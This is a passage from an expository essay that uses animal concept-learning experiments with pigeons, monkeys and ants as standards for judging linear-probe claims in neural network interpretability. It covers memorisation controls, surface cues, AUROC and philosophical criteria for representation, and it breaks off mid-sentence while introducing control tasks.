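# Animal Concept Tests as Standards for Concept Probes in Neural Networks

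## Concept experiments with animals and linear probes in neural networks

Comparative psychologists, who study learning and thought across species, have trained pigeons, monkeys, fish and bees to sort pictures and other stimuli into categories. In this research, a concept is a basis for responding that extends to new members of a category and that neither memorised items nor a single surface feature can explain. Sorting the training pictures correctly is therefore not enough to show that an animal has a concept, and the decisive tests come after training. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to pick out examples of something (true statements, say, or pictures of three objects) from the numbers that a network computes internally. When the classifier does well, they often say that the network "encodes"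 the concept. Both fields have to work out what produced a successful sorting of examples, so the animal tests offer a standard for judging claims about probes.

### Training and testing an animal

In *Pigeons show how meta-control enables decision-making in an ambiguous world*, Manns, Otto and Salm (2021) trained pigeons to tell photographs containing a cat from similar photographs without one, and to do the same with dogs. Each bird learned one category with its left eye and the other with its right, so that the experimenters could compare the two halves of the brain. The rest of the procedure is common. On each trial the pigeon saw two pictures. Pecking the picture with the animal brought food, and pecking the other switched off the light in the box for four seconds. Training continued until the bird chose correctly on more than 80% of trials in two consecutive sessions with each eye,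 which took 142 sessions on average.

A pigeon that reaches this point can discriminate, meaning that it responds differently to two sets of stimuli, whatever the basis for the difference. To find out more about the basis, the experimenters mixed new pictures in with the old ones and gave neither food nor darkness after choices between the new ones. Food would have taught the birds the right answers during the test, so their responses to a picture's third showing would have reflected what they had learned since the first. Experimenters who do reward test trials can avoid this problem by counting only the first response to each new picture. But animals stop responding when food stops coming, so before the test Manns and colleagues reduced the rewards from every correct choice to 40% of them, which got the birds used to correct pecks without food. The birds chose the new cat and dog pictures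 significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

Other experiments use a "go/no-go" format, in which the animal sees one picture at a time. It earns food by pecking at members of the category and gains nothing by pecking at other pictures. According to *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022), most early studies of categorisation used this format, including Herrnstein and Loveland's 1964 pigeon study.

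### Perceptual, associative and relational concepts

Researchers usually sort animal concepts into three classes, according to what holds the members together.

The members of a perceptual concept look alike. *Concept Learning in Animals* (Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, 2008) describes pigeons that learned to "name" photographs of cats, flowers, cars and chairs by pecking one of four keys, with ten photographs in each category. After training, the birds were right on 81% of the old photographs (their baseline performance) and 64% of new ones (their transfer performance), where guessing would give 25%.

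An associative concept groups items that need not look alike. *Associative concept learning in animals* (2014) defines it as a class whose members become interchangeable because each is linked to the same other stimulus, outcome or response. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, give a pigeon experiment as an example. The birds learned to choose a large circle after a red light or a vertical line, and a small circle after a green light or a horizontal line. They then learned new responses to the colours only, choosing blue after red and white after green. When the experimenters brought back the lines, the birds tended to choose blue after the vertical line and white after the horizontal one, although they had never seen those combinations.

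Relational concepts concern how items relate to each other, and sameness is the most studied of them. Stabinger and colleagues point out that a single cup can belong to the perceptual concept "cup", but sameness requires at least two cups.

Most studies of sameness use one of two procedures. In one, the same/different task, the animal makes one response if two items are identical and another if they differ. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes a pigeon version in which the bird pecks at one photograph and a second appears. The bird then gets food for pecking the second photograph if the two match, or a white square if they do not.

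In matching-to-sample, the animal sees a sample and two comparison items, and earns food by choosing the comparison identical to the sample. In *Visual Discrimination Task in Guppies Using a Simultaneous Matching-to-Sample Procedure* (2025), Gjinaj, Dadda and Miletto Petrazzini kept the sample in view between the two comparisons while the fish chose.

Both tasks test for a relation only when the animal is given new items. A pigeon trained with red and green samples can succeed by learning two separate habits, "after red, peck red" and "after green, peck green", and the psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that pigeons did no more than this. In a harder variant, relational matching, the animal must match one pair of items to another pair that shows the same relation but shares no items with the first.

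Pusch and colleagues use "concept" only for groupings that are not based on shared appearance, so they would call the cats and chairs above perceptual categories. The broader usage, which covers both, is more convenient here because interpretability researchers apply "concept" to almost anything with a label.

Stabinger and colleagues have already related the three classes to deep learning. They observed that the ordinary test of an image classifier, which has to label pictures absent from its training set, is almost identical to the animal test for perceptual concepts. Their comparison concerned what whole networks can learn to do, whereas a probe tests for concepts inside the network.

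### Activations, probes and concept directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the activations for that input. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer computes one such list for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain that each layer adds its results to the list it receives from the layer before. In the model in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), the list for each token has 2,304 numbers. Researchers can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions, which is why they speak of "directions".

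*What are They Thinking?* (2026) sets out how to train a probe. The researcher collects examples with and without the concept, runs each one through the network, records the activations at a chosen layer and attaches the label. An algorithm then fits a linear classifier to most of these labelled lists, and the researcher tests it on the remainder. The classifier computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. A score above zero counts as "concept present".

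Nothing in the network changes during this procedure, and here a probe experiment departs from a pigeon experiment. The pigeon learns the task. The network finished its own training earlier, usually on a different task, and the only thing that learns the labels is the small classifier that the researcher has attached to it. A good score is therefore the joint product of the two. *What are They Thinking?* notes a common criticism along these lines, that a probe may learn the feature itself instead of detecting it in the activations. (The shared vocabulary is an accident. When *Discrimination of Complex Human Behavior by Pigeons (Columba livia) and Humans* speaks of "probe trials", it means trials without food.)

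The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on the activations' position along it. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes this direction as perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. One can also find a direction without fitting a classifier, by subtracting the mean activations of the negative examples from those of the positive examples. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses this method and puts the threshold halfway between the mean scores of the two classes. Both methods produce a vector called a concept direction. To score a new input, one projects its activations onto this vector. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) states the usual interpretation, which is that the further the input lies along the direction, the more it exhibits the concept.

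That reading takes w to describe the network as well as the classifier, which depends on the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis, in the wording Elhage and co-workers popularised in 2022, is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, link its appeal to an older finding about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. The difference between the embeddings of "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those of "man" and "woman", so adding a single male-to-female vector to "king" gives a vector close to "queen". Barez and colleagues take the hypothesis to imply both that projecting activations onto the direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and that adding the direction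 to the activations shifts the network's behaviour accordingly.

The strong version of the claim, that networks represent all their features linearly, has known counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that they represent some features linearly, has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues complain that hardly any result could refute it. They want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. One of their cases shows why the definition matters. Researchers trained linear probes on a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes trained on the same boards with the stones labeled "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

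### A worked example

Suppose a network layer has two activations and there are four training pictures. Two pictures show a cat and have activations (4, 2) and (2, 2), while the two without a cat have activations (1, 2) and (1, 0). The cat average is (3, 2) and the other average is (1, 1), so the difference of means gives w = (2, 1). Along this direction, the cat average scores 2×3 + 1×2 = 8 and the other average scores 2×1 + 1×1 = 3. The halfway point is 5.5, so b = −5.5. After adding b, the cat pictures score 4.5 and 0.5 and the others score −1.5 and −3.5, so the probe classifies all four correctly.

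Now give it six new pictures:

| Picture | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat A | (3, 3) | 3.5 |
| Cat B | (3, 1) | 1.5 |
| Cat C | (2, 1) | −0.5 |
| No cat D | (1, 4) | 0.5 |
| No cat E | (1, 1) | −2.5 |
| No cat F | (0, 1) | −4.5 |

With the threshold at zero, the probe misses cat C and raises a false alarm on D, so its accuracy is four out of six, or 67%. Researchers often also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. Cats A and B each outscore all three negatives, and cat C outscores E and F but not D. The positive example therefore scores higher in 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.89.

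The two figures differ because AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores. Changing b shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't affect the AUROC, so a probe can rank new material well even if its threshold is wrong for that material.

The example also shows that two probes can both classify every training picture correctly and still perform differently on new pictures. A second probe, with w = (1, 0) and b = −1.5, ignores the second activation and classifies the same four training pictures without error. It also classifies all six new pictures correctly, with an AUROC of 1.

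### Four explanations for a good score

A training score does not explain how a pigeon trained to peck at pictures of cats recognizes them, or how a probe separates pictures of three objects from pictures of two. In both cases, at least four things could explain the success.

The first possibility is that the pigeon memorised each training photograph together with its outcome. A probe can do something similar with its weights, which are its only memory. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* that a probe can reach high performance by memorising word identities. A probe for nouns might in effect store a list of the words labelled "noun".

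The basis could also be a surface cue, meaning a feature that occurs with the category in the training material but does not define it. If most of the cats sat on carpets, pecking at carpets would be rewarded nearly as often as pecking at cats. In an example from Barez and colleagues, word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may pick up word frequency.

A regime-specific feature is harder to dismiss as a mistake. A regime is a kind of stimulus in which a concept can appear. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) uses handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres as regimes for number. A probe trained on handwritten digits could respond to the shape of the numeral 3. Because that shape identifies a three in anyone's handwriting, testing on more handwritten digits would not lower the probe's score, even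 though the shape would not help it recognize three raised fingers.

Finally, the basis could be the concept itself, which is whatever the threes have in common across digits, fingers and spheres, or whatever the cats have in common across carpets and lawns.

These explanations are compatible. Manns and colleagues concluded that their pigeons could choose either from memory or by category. When the experimenters paired a familiar picture from one category with a new picture from the other, the birds pecked at the familiar one more often.

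## What "has a concept" and "encodes a concept" claim

If a pigeon chooses new cat pictures more often than chance, memory for the old pictures cannot fully explain its choices. Whether the pigeon "has the concept of a cat" depends on what the phrase means. Psychologists and philosophers have used it for anything from a pattern in the bird's pecking to a kind of representation in its head. The meaning of "encodes a concept" varies just as widely when researchers apply it to networks.

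### Having a concept

The least demanding definition comes from the psychologists Keller and Schoenfeld, whom *conceptualization in pigeons evolution* (2016) quotes as saying that the essence of concepts is "generalization within classes and discrimination between classes". A child who says "puppy" to dogs but not to cats meets this definition, and so does a pigeon that pecks when a picture shows a person and holds back when it does not. On this view the word "concept" adds nothing to generalisation, because it names a way of responding and leaves the cause open. The definition is easy to apply, but a pigeon that responds to carpets could also meet it for cats if every new picture of a cat showed the cat on a carpet.

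Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, wanted the word "concept" to describe something about the cause of an animal's behavior. Their main example was a 1976 study in which Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable trained pigeons to sort pictures by whether they showed trees, water or a particular person. The pictures included hard cases, such as distant trees, and near misses, such as celery and a vine climbing a wall. The pigeons sorted them well, and many researchers cited the study as proof that pigeons have concepts. Allen and Hauser accepted that some internal representation must guide the sorting but denied that it had to be a concept of a tree.

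Allen and Hauser compared the pigeons to a person who has learned to pick out distributors from a pile of engine parts. Distributors look alike, so someone who doesn't know what they do can still sort them by shape. Someone who knows their function can also accept an oddly shaped part that does the same job, and sometimes reject a part that only looks right. Allen and Hauser described the first person as able to recognise a distributor, and the second as able to recognise something *as* a distributor. Only the second ability requires a representation that is separate from the perceptual features used to identify the thing.

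Ants are their clearest example of an animal that can recognise members of a category without recognising them as members of it. Workers of the species *Pogonomyrmex barbatus* carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile. The biologist E. O. Wilson reported that they do the same with almost any inoffensive object daubed with oleic acid, including live nestmates. In an ordinary nest the things that smell of oleic acid are the dead ants, so the workers reliably recognise dead ants without recognising them as dead. People can also mistake the living for the dead, but they can then change what they count as evidence of death. For example, people stopped treating a missing pulse as proof of death after cardiopulmonary resuscitation was introduced.

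Allen and Hauser designed two thought experiments around this flexibility. In one, the experimenter waits until an infant vervet monkey has died and then plays a recording of its distress call from a hidden speaker. Vervet mothers normally look towards their own infant's call. If the mother no longer responds, she may be using what she learned from seeing the death to change how she treats the call, or she may not have heard it. If she does look towards the speaker, Allen and Hauser say, that is neither evidence that she has a concept nor proof that she lacks one.

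In the other experiment, the experimenter gives an animal a drug that makes it appear dead, and its companions see it revive. The experimenter later drugs the same animal again, and then a different one. If the companions react differently from the first time in both cases, they have changed what they take as evidence of death and applied the change to a new individual. If they react as before, they apparently do not distinguish death from its signs.

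This standard suits some concepts better than others. Allen and Hauser explicitly set aside concepts such as "red" and "square", which are closely tied to perception. It would be odd to require a pigeon's or a network's concept of red to be independent of how red things look.

Eight years later Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, turned the idea of changing one's evidence into a general criterion. It is reasonable to attribute a concept of X to an organism, on this proposal, when the organism

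- systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs,
- can detect some of its own errors in doing so, and
- can learn to discriminate better because it detects them.

The second condition provides most of the evidence that an animal has a concept. When an animal mistakes a bush for a cat, its perception fits "cat". To detect the mistake, it needs a standard that differs from that perception, and Allen argued that only an internal representation worth calling a concept could provide one.

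Young vervets are the usual example. They give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, sometimes give the wrong one, and improve over time. Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, takes this to satisfy all three conditions. But improvement alone is weak evidence, because an animal could improve without detecting its own errors if others' reactions rewarded its correct calls. Parellada reports that Allen acknowledged nobody had thoroughly investigated the conditions about error.

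Allen also treated the conditions as evidence of a concept, not as a definition of one. He compared them to a victim's blood on a suspect's socks, which is a good reason to suspect murder but not part of what murder is. Parellada finds the analogy misleading because we know what murder is before we look at any socks, but we have no settled idea of an animal concept for the conditions to be evidence of. He therefore reads them as a proposal about what animal concepts are, and as sufficient for having one. The dispute matters little when an animal meets the conditions, and on either reading an animal that fails them may still have a concept, because neither treats them as necessary.

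The philosopher Donald Davidson set a much stricter standard. He held that believing anything about cats requires many other beliefs, a grasp of the difference between true and false belief, and hence language. No sorting experiment could show that a pigeon meets this standard.

Herrnstein's (1990) *Levels of stimulus control* falls between these extremes. It divides the ability to categorise into five steps: simple discrimination, rote categorisation, open-ended categorisation, concepts and abstract relations. He concluded that animals readily reach the level of concepts and can sometimes, with difficulty, reach abstract relations, where humans are far ahead of them. His scheme places concepts a step above open-ended categorisation, whereas Keller and Schoenfeld had equated the two. It also replaces the yes-or-no question of whether an animal has a concept with several smaller questions,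 each of which needs its own evidence.

Most of the experiments discussed here use a working definition that is stricter than Keller and Schoenfeld's but weaker than Allen's. It excludes performance that relies on memorised items or a single surface feature, but does not require the animal to notice its own mistakes.

### Encoding a concept

When researchers write that a network encodes a concept, they may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the concept's label is *decodable*, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the activations. A stronger claim is that a direction in activation space *tracks* the concept rather than the things that usually accompany it. The strongest claim is that the network *uses* the direction, so that changing the direction would change the network's behaviour.

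The field's vocabulary makes these claims easy to confuse. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that "feature" sometimes refers to part of a network, such as a direction in activation space, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Philosophers call the internal part the vehicle of a representation, and what it represents its content. A researcher who fits a probe to pictures labelled "cat" and calls the result "the cat direction" has found a possible vehicle and named it after the content it is supposed to have, but still has to show that the direction represents cats.

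In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) gives the most explicit account of when a pattern of activations represents a property. A pattern does so if the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks that different theories of representation could adapt and, like Allen, does not treat them as strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

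The information criterion has a precise form. Let Z be the label and h the activations. The mutual information between them is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities fall short of the true labels, can never be lower than the remaining uncertainty. Suppose half the pictures in a set show cats, so that H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, at most 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain, and the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the label. A good enough probe therefore guarantees that the information is there.

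A system can carry information about a category without having a concept of it. The pixels of a photograph carry information about whether it shows a cat, but nobody would say the pixels have a concept of a cat. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses tree rings, which covary with the tree's age, as an example of the most basic kind of information. It argues that a system can likewise have high mutual information with something in its environment and still contain no state that represents it.

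Harding's use criterion addresses this gap. Researchers reduce the information that the activations carry about the property, leave the activations otherwise unchanged, and check whether the network does its task worse. They don't know how the later layers read the information, so removing what one probe detects might leave the same information available in another form. Harding therefore requires the change to reduce the information available to every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. Candidates include linear probes and probes no larger than necessary.

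The misrepresentation criterion requires that a representation can be wrong. In one of Harding's invented examples, the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some state of the model stands for "verb" and can occur when the word is a noun. If the state counted as correct no matter what produced it, calling it a representation of verbs would be meaningless.

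Philosophers disagree about whether to keep this criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to Harding's on information and use but drops misrepresentation because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success or failure. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* sets a stricter condition than Harding does. The system's own organisation must register the failure, and an outside observer's judgment of a mismatch is not enough. That paper is about the origin of representations, not about animals, but its condition is close to Allen's requirement that an organism detect its own errors. A standard probe experiment cannot meet this condition, because the researcher's labels determine what counts as a mistake.

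*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for one kind of representation, belief. A network can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that what the researcher decodes should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. "Paris is the capital of France" is a suitable test item, unlike "humans have free will." But on settled questions, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe could track one of these instead of truth and still score well.

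*Coherence* requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. If a model places the cup to the right of the dog, it should also place the dog to the left of the cup, and the same decoding method should work for "and" and "not". Researchers can check this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the decoded beliefs should not include both "even" and "odd". But coherence is also too weak by itself. "Believed by most Westerners" can be roughly as coherent as "true", and Herrmann and Levinstein cite earlier probes, trained for accuracy or for coherence, that failed on reworded sentences.

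*Uniformity* requires the same decoding scheme to work across topics. If a network stored truth along one line but reversed the direction when the topic changed from geography to biology, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two schemes. *Use* requires the representation to guide what the model writes.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from a different idea, that understanding consists in grasping connections. Beckmann and Queloz call the most basic form conceptual understanding, which arises when a model brings many descriptions or appearances of one thing under a single internal feature. Their main example is a direction that Templeton and colleagues identified in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. It responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in images, and in indirect descriptions such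 as "the colored bridge in SF".

Beckmann and Queloz do not think this sensitivity is enough, because a feature for bridges or famous landmarks would respond to the same inputs. They also ask for specificity, and Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. As evidence of a causal role, Beckmann and Queloz cite an experiment in which forcing the feature to ten times its normal maximum led the model to describe itself as the bridge. They suggest that this error also recalls the idea that concepts can be misapplied. But the researchers caused the error and observers identified it, so it has little to do with the self-correction that interested Allen.

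Templeton and colleagues found the feature with a sparse autoencoder, which searches activations for recurring directions without using labels, and then worked out what the feature responded to. With a probe, the researcher chooses the label before training, which makes it easier to mistake the label for the content of the representation.

### From a probe's score to a concept

Written out in full, the usual reasoning from a probe to a concept has four lines:

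1. A probe separates held-out examples of X from held-out non-examples.
2. So the label "X" is decodable from the activations.
3. So the direction tracks X.
4. So the network has the concept of X.

Line 1 nearly guarantees line 2, by Harding's argument about mutual information. Line 1 itself needs checking, because a probe that has only memorised words can still pass if the held-out sentences reuse the nouns from the training sentences.

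Line 3 follows from line 2 only if we assume that nothing else in the data separates the examples equally well. That assumption fails when all the cats sit on carpets, or when the true statements are also the ones that are easy to look up. Keller and Schoenfeld's definition would hardly distinguish a concept from a feature that coincides with it, but Allen and Hauser's distinction between recognising an X and recognising something as an X depends on that difference.

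Line 4 adds a claim about the network's own processing. A direction might track cats perfectly even if no later layer uses it. Most of the accounts above therefore require some form of use for representation, belief or understanding.

Comparative psychologists did not develop their tests with probes in mind, so the following matching of tests to lines is a proposal.

| Animal test | What the experimenter does | Line examined |
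|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Presents new items, or trains on groups of items put together at random | 1: the success extends beyond the training items |
| Surface cues | Separates the category from features that usually accompany it | 3: the direction follows X and not the cue |
| Unfamiliar kinds of stimulus | Presents X in a form absent from training | 3: the direction follows X in more than one form |
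| Category boundaries | Presents non-members that closely resemble members | 3: the direction stops where X stops |
| Relations | Presents a familiar relation between new items | 3: the direction follows the relation and not the items |
| Class membership | Teaches a new response to some members and tests the others | 4: the network treats the members as one class |

Most of the tests bear on line 3, where probe experiments also most often lack evidence. None of the tests examines Allen's condition about detecting one's own errors. An experimenter who tried to test a network for that would have to study what the network does after a mistake, which a single probe score does not record.

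### Whether the test concerns the probe or the network

A serious objection to applying these tests to neural networks is that the pigeon itself learns the task, whereas only the probe learns the researcher's labels. If a pigeon trained on pictures of cats with carpets ignores cats on lawns, the pigeon has learned a cue that doesn't generalize. When a probe fails in the same way, the flaw may be in the probe rather than the network.

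The probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to concepts. *DirectProbe* (2021) observes that the results depend on the type of classifier, the training algorithm and even the classifier's starting values. Nonetheless, according to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers commonly take low performance to mean that the property is absent from the activations.

The best reply is to narrow the conclusion. A failed test counts against the claim that *this direction* tracks the concept. It does not show that the network lacks the concept, or even that the same layer contains no better direction. The narrower conclusion is enough for many purposes. For example, a developer who plans to monitor a model with a particular "deception direction" needs to know whether that direction tracks deception in unfamiliar conversations. If it doesn't, the monitor is unreliable, however well the model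 represents deception elsewhere.

Two invented image networks, A and B, illustrate the distinction. Each has a layer with two activations. In network A, the first activation is 1 when the picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise, and the second is 3 when the picture contains a carpet and 0 otherwise. Network A answers "cat" whenever the first activation is above 0.5, so it is always right. Network B's second activation works the same way as network A's, but its first is always 0.

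A researcher trains a probe on each network using only pictures of cats on carpets and pictures of empty lawns. Subtracting the mean activations gives w = (1, 3) for network A and w = (0, 3) for network B. Placing the thresholds halfway between the two groups gives b = −5 for A and b = −4.5 for B. The researcher then tests both probes on pictures of cats on lawns and pictures of empty carpets.

| Picture | Activations in A | Probe score in A | Activations in B | Probe score in B |
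|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on carpet (training) | (1, 3) | 5 | (0, 3) | 4.5 |
| Empty lawn (training) | (0, 0) | −5 | (0, 0) | −4.5 |
| Cat on lawn (new) | (1, 0) | −4 | (0, 0) | −4.5 |
| Empty carpet (new) | (0, 3) | 4 | (0, 3) | 4.5 |

Both probes classify every training picture correctly and every new one incorrectly, so the failed test doesn't distinguish the two networks. In both cases, the researcher should conclude that the probe's direction tracks carpets. It would be wrong to conclude that network A has no concept of a cat, because A labels every picture correctly using an activation that the probe weighted too lightly.

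Fitting new probes to all four kinds of picture distinguishes the two networks. For network A, the difference of means becomes (1, 0), and the probe classifies everything correctly. For network B, the difference is (0, 0), which gives no direction. A more elaborate classifier would not help, because a cat on a lawn and an empty lawn produce identical activations in B. In this artificial case the researcher can rule out the concept at that layer, though an earlier layer might still distinguish the two pictures. Activations in real networks are rarely identical, so a researcher who fails to find a better direction may still not know whether one exists.

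The pigeon test partly shares this problem. A bird that learned to peck at carpets may also be able to tell cats from other animals, even though its training never required it to. The test shows what the bird's pecking depended on, not everything the bird can recognise. But the bird did use the carpet rule, so the rule explains its pecking, whereas the probe's carpet rule exists only in the probe's weights, which network A never uses.

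Some failures do count against the network if having a concept requires the kind of unity that Beckmann and Queloz describe. A network might have one direction for the numeral 3, an unrelated one for three raised fingers, and nothing that responds to both. It could label every picture correctly and still have no single representation of three. Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard would count against it for the same reason. But to establish that a network lacks a single representation, a researcher would have to show that no common direction exists, and the failure of a probe trained only on numerals is not enough to show this.

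If a probe trained only on numerals also picks out three raised fingers, its success is easier to credit to the network, because the probe's weights cannot have stored anything about fingers it never saw in training. The network must have placed the two kinds of picture in similar positions along the probe's direction. But the two kinds of picture may share something other than number, such as the amount of ink or skin in the image, so the researcher has to vary such features separately before concluding that the direction tracks the number three.

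## Telling a learned category from memorised items

A pigeon or a probe that has only memorised its training items has no basis for classifying new ones. Animal researchers therefore test with new items, and they also measure how well the animal could have done from memory alone.

### Pigeons and new pictures

*Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable, 1976), which Allen and Hauser discussed, is the classic test with new items. Four of its 11 pigeons learned to pick out pictures with trees in them, three learned water, and four learned one particular woman, whom Cable photographed over about a year. Each daily session had 80 slides, roughly half of them examples, shown for an average of 30 seconds each. Pecking at an example earned food at irregular intervals. Pecking at a non-example earned nothing and kept the slide on the screen for at least another ten seconds.

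For about 75 sessions, the slides came from a pool of 500 to 700, so the birds saw many of them repeatedly. The next ten sessions used only new pictures, 800 in each experiment. The birds still got food during these sessions, so the experimenters counted only the pecks a bird made at an example before its first reward on that slide.

Some birds pecked much faster than others, and most drifted up or down within a session, so no fixed rate could count as "yes". Herrnstein and colleagues instead ranked the 80 slides by pecking rate and computed

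ρ = U / (n₁n₂)

where n₁ is the number of examples and n₂ the number of non-examples. U, the Mann–Whitney statistic, counts the pairs of one example and one non-example in which the bird pecked faster at the example. The product n₁n₂ is the number of all such pairs, so ρ is the proportion of pairs in the right order. That makes it the AUROC, as the paper itself notes. In the earlier worked example with six pictures, U is 8 and n₁n₂ is 9, which gives the same 0.89.

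The experimenters took each bird's median ρ over the new-picture sessions and averaged the medians within each experiment. The averages were .853 for trees, .790 for water and .790 for the woman. Forty examples and 40 non-examples make 1,600 pairs, so a score of .853 means about 1,365 pairs were in the right order. Of the 108 sessions with usable data, 103 were clearly better than chance, and the birds did about as well as in training sessions that mixed old and new slides.

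These figures are not comparable with a probe's AUROC on other material. Herrnstein and colleagues did not conclude even that trees were easier than water, because the scores depended on how obscure the chosen pictures were.

The experimenters also worried that the birds were responding to something other than the pictures, such as a faint noise from the switching circuitry. So they picked 80 new slides that they found easy and 80 that they found hard. On the hard set, nine of the 11 birds dropped to about chance. On the easy set, four birds did better than usual, five did about as well as usual, and two failed, both of which had just been through the hard set. A bird that relied on noise should have done equally well on both sets. Only one bird did about equally well on both, and the experimenters left open what it was responding to.

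### How much a pigeon can memorise

The new pictures were necessary because pigeons are very good at memorising old ones. In 1984 Vaughan and Greene divided 320 slides at random into 160 that brought food and 160 that did not. No shared feature defined either group, yet the pigeons learned to tell them apart. Two years later they could still sort at least 160 of the slides better than chance.

Vaughan and Greene also scored their birds by ranking, and Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005) pointed out that a bird can rank 320 slides better than chance while remembering far fewer than 320. To count how many pictures a bird remembered, Cook and colleagues gave two pigeons a choice between a left and a right food hopper and picked the correct side for each picture at random. They kept adding pictures for more than 700 sessions. By the end, one bird was right 73% of the time on more than 1,800 pictures,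 and the other was right 76% of the time on more than 1,600.

If a bird is always right about the pictures it remembers and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is m + (1 − m)/2, where m is the proportion it remembers. The first bird's accuracy of 0.73 gives m = 0.46, or about 840 of the 1,825 pictures. The published estimate, averaged over both birds and the last months of testing, was about 830.

A score of 80% on a few dozen training photographs is therefore well within reach of a pigeon that has learned nothing about cats. What memory cannot supply is an answer for a new item, as von Fersen and Delius, in *Long-term Retention of Many Visual Patterns by Pigeons*, showed with small geometric shapes. They assigned 100 shapes at random to the rewarded class and 625 to the unrewarded class, and showed one of each on every trial. Three pigeons completed the 224 training sessions. In later tests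 they chose correctly on 77.5% of trials with familiar pairs and on 51.3% when both shapes were new, which is no better than guessing. (When only the unrewarded shape was new, they did better than usual, at 85.7%, apparently because they could pick the more familiar of the two.)

The pigeons that Zentall and colleagues described scored only 17 points lower on new photographs of cats, flowers, cars and chairs than on old ones, and they stayed far above chance. Memory for particular pictures may explain the drop, but it can't easily explain why the pigeons still did so well on the new photographs.

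Random groupings can also serve as a direct comparison for real categories. In 1988, Wasserman, Kiedinger and Bhatt trained some pigeons to give the same response to all the pictures of a kind, and others to give the same response to an arbitrary mixture of kinds, which they called a pseudo-category. The pigeons trained on real categories learned more readily. Both groups had pictures to memorise, so the difference between them reflects what the pictures within a category have in common.

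A third approach is never to repeat a photograph. Wasserman's *Conceptualization in pigeons* reports that pigeons have sorted as many as 2,000 photographs from up to 16 categories, even when they never saw the same photograph twice.

A bird might still remember several hundred tree pictures and peck at any new slide that looks enough like one of them. Herrnstein and colleagues took their new slides from the same collection as the old ones, so close resemblances were likely. Psychologists disagree about whether sorting by resemblance counts as having a category. It matters more here that a bird sorting this way should get worse as the new items look less like the old ones.

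### Random labels for probes

The number of items a linear probe can memorise depends on how many activations it reads. On a layer with d activations, it can reproduce any assignment of two labels to d + 1 items, unless their activations line up in a special way. With two activations, for example, it can reproduce any labelling of three pictures that don't lie on one line. With the 2,304 activations of the language model mentioned earlier, it can do this for 2,305 items, nearly three times as many as Cook's pigeons memorised. Perfect accuracy on a training set of that size is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned a category.

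Researchers therefore report accuracy on held-out examples, but held-out sentences mostly reuse words from the training sentences. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe could gain from memorising those words. The paper does not cite the pigeon research, but its method is close to the use of pseudo-categories.

Their main example was part of speech. They ran English sentences through ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to predict which of 45 tags (singular noun, past-tense verb and so on) belonged to each word. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. The only way to do well on the control task is to recognise each word and remember its arbitrary tag. The selectivity of a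 probe is then

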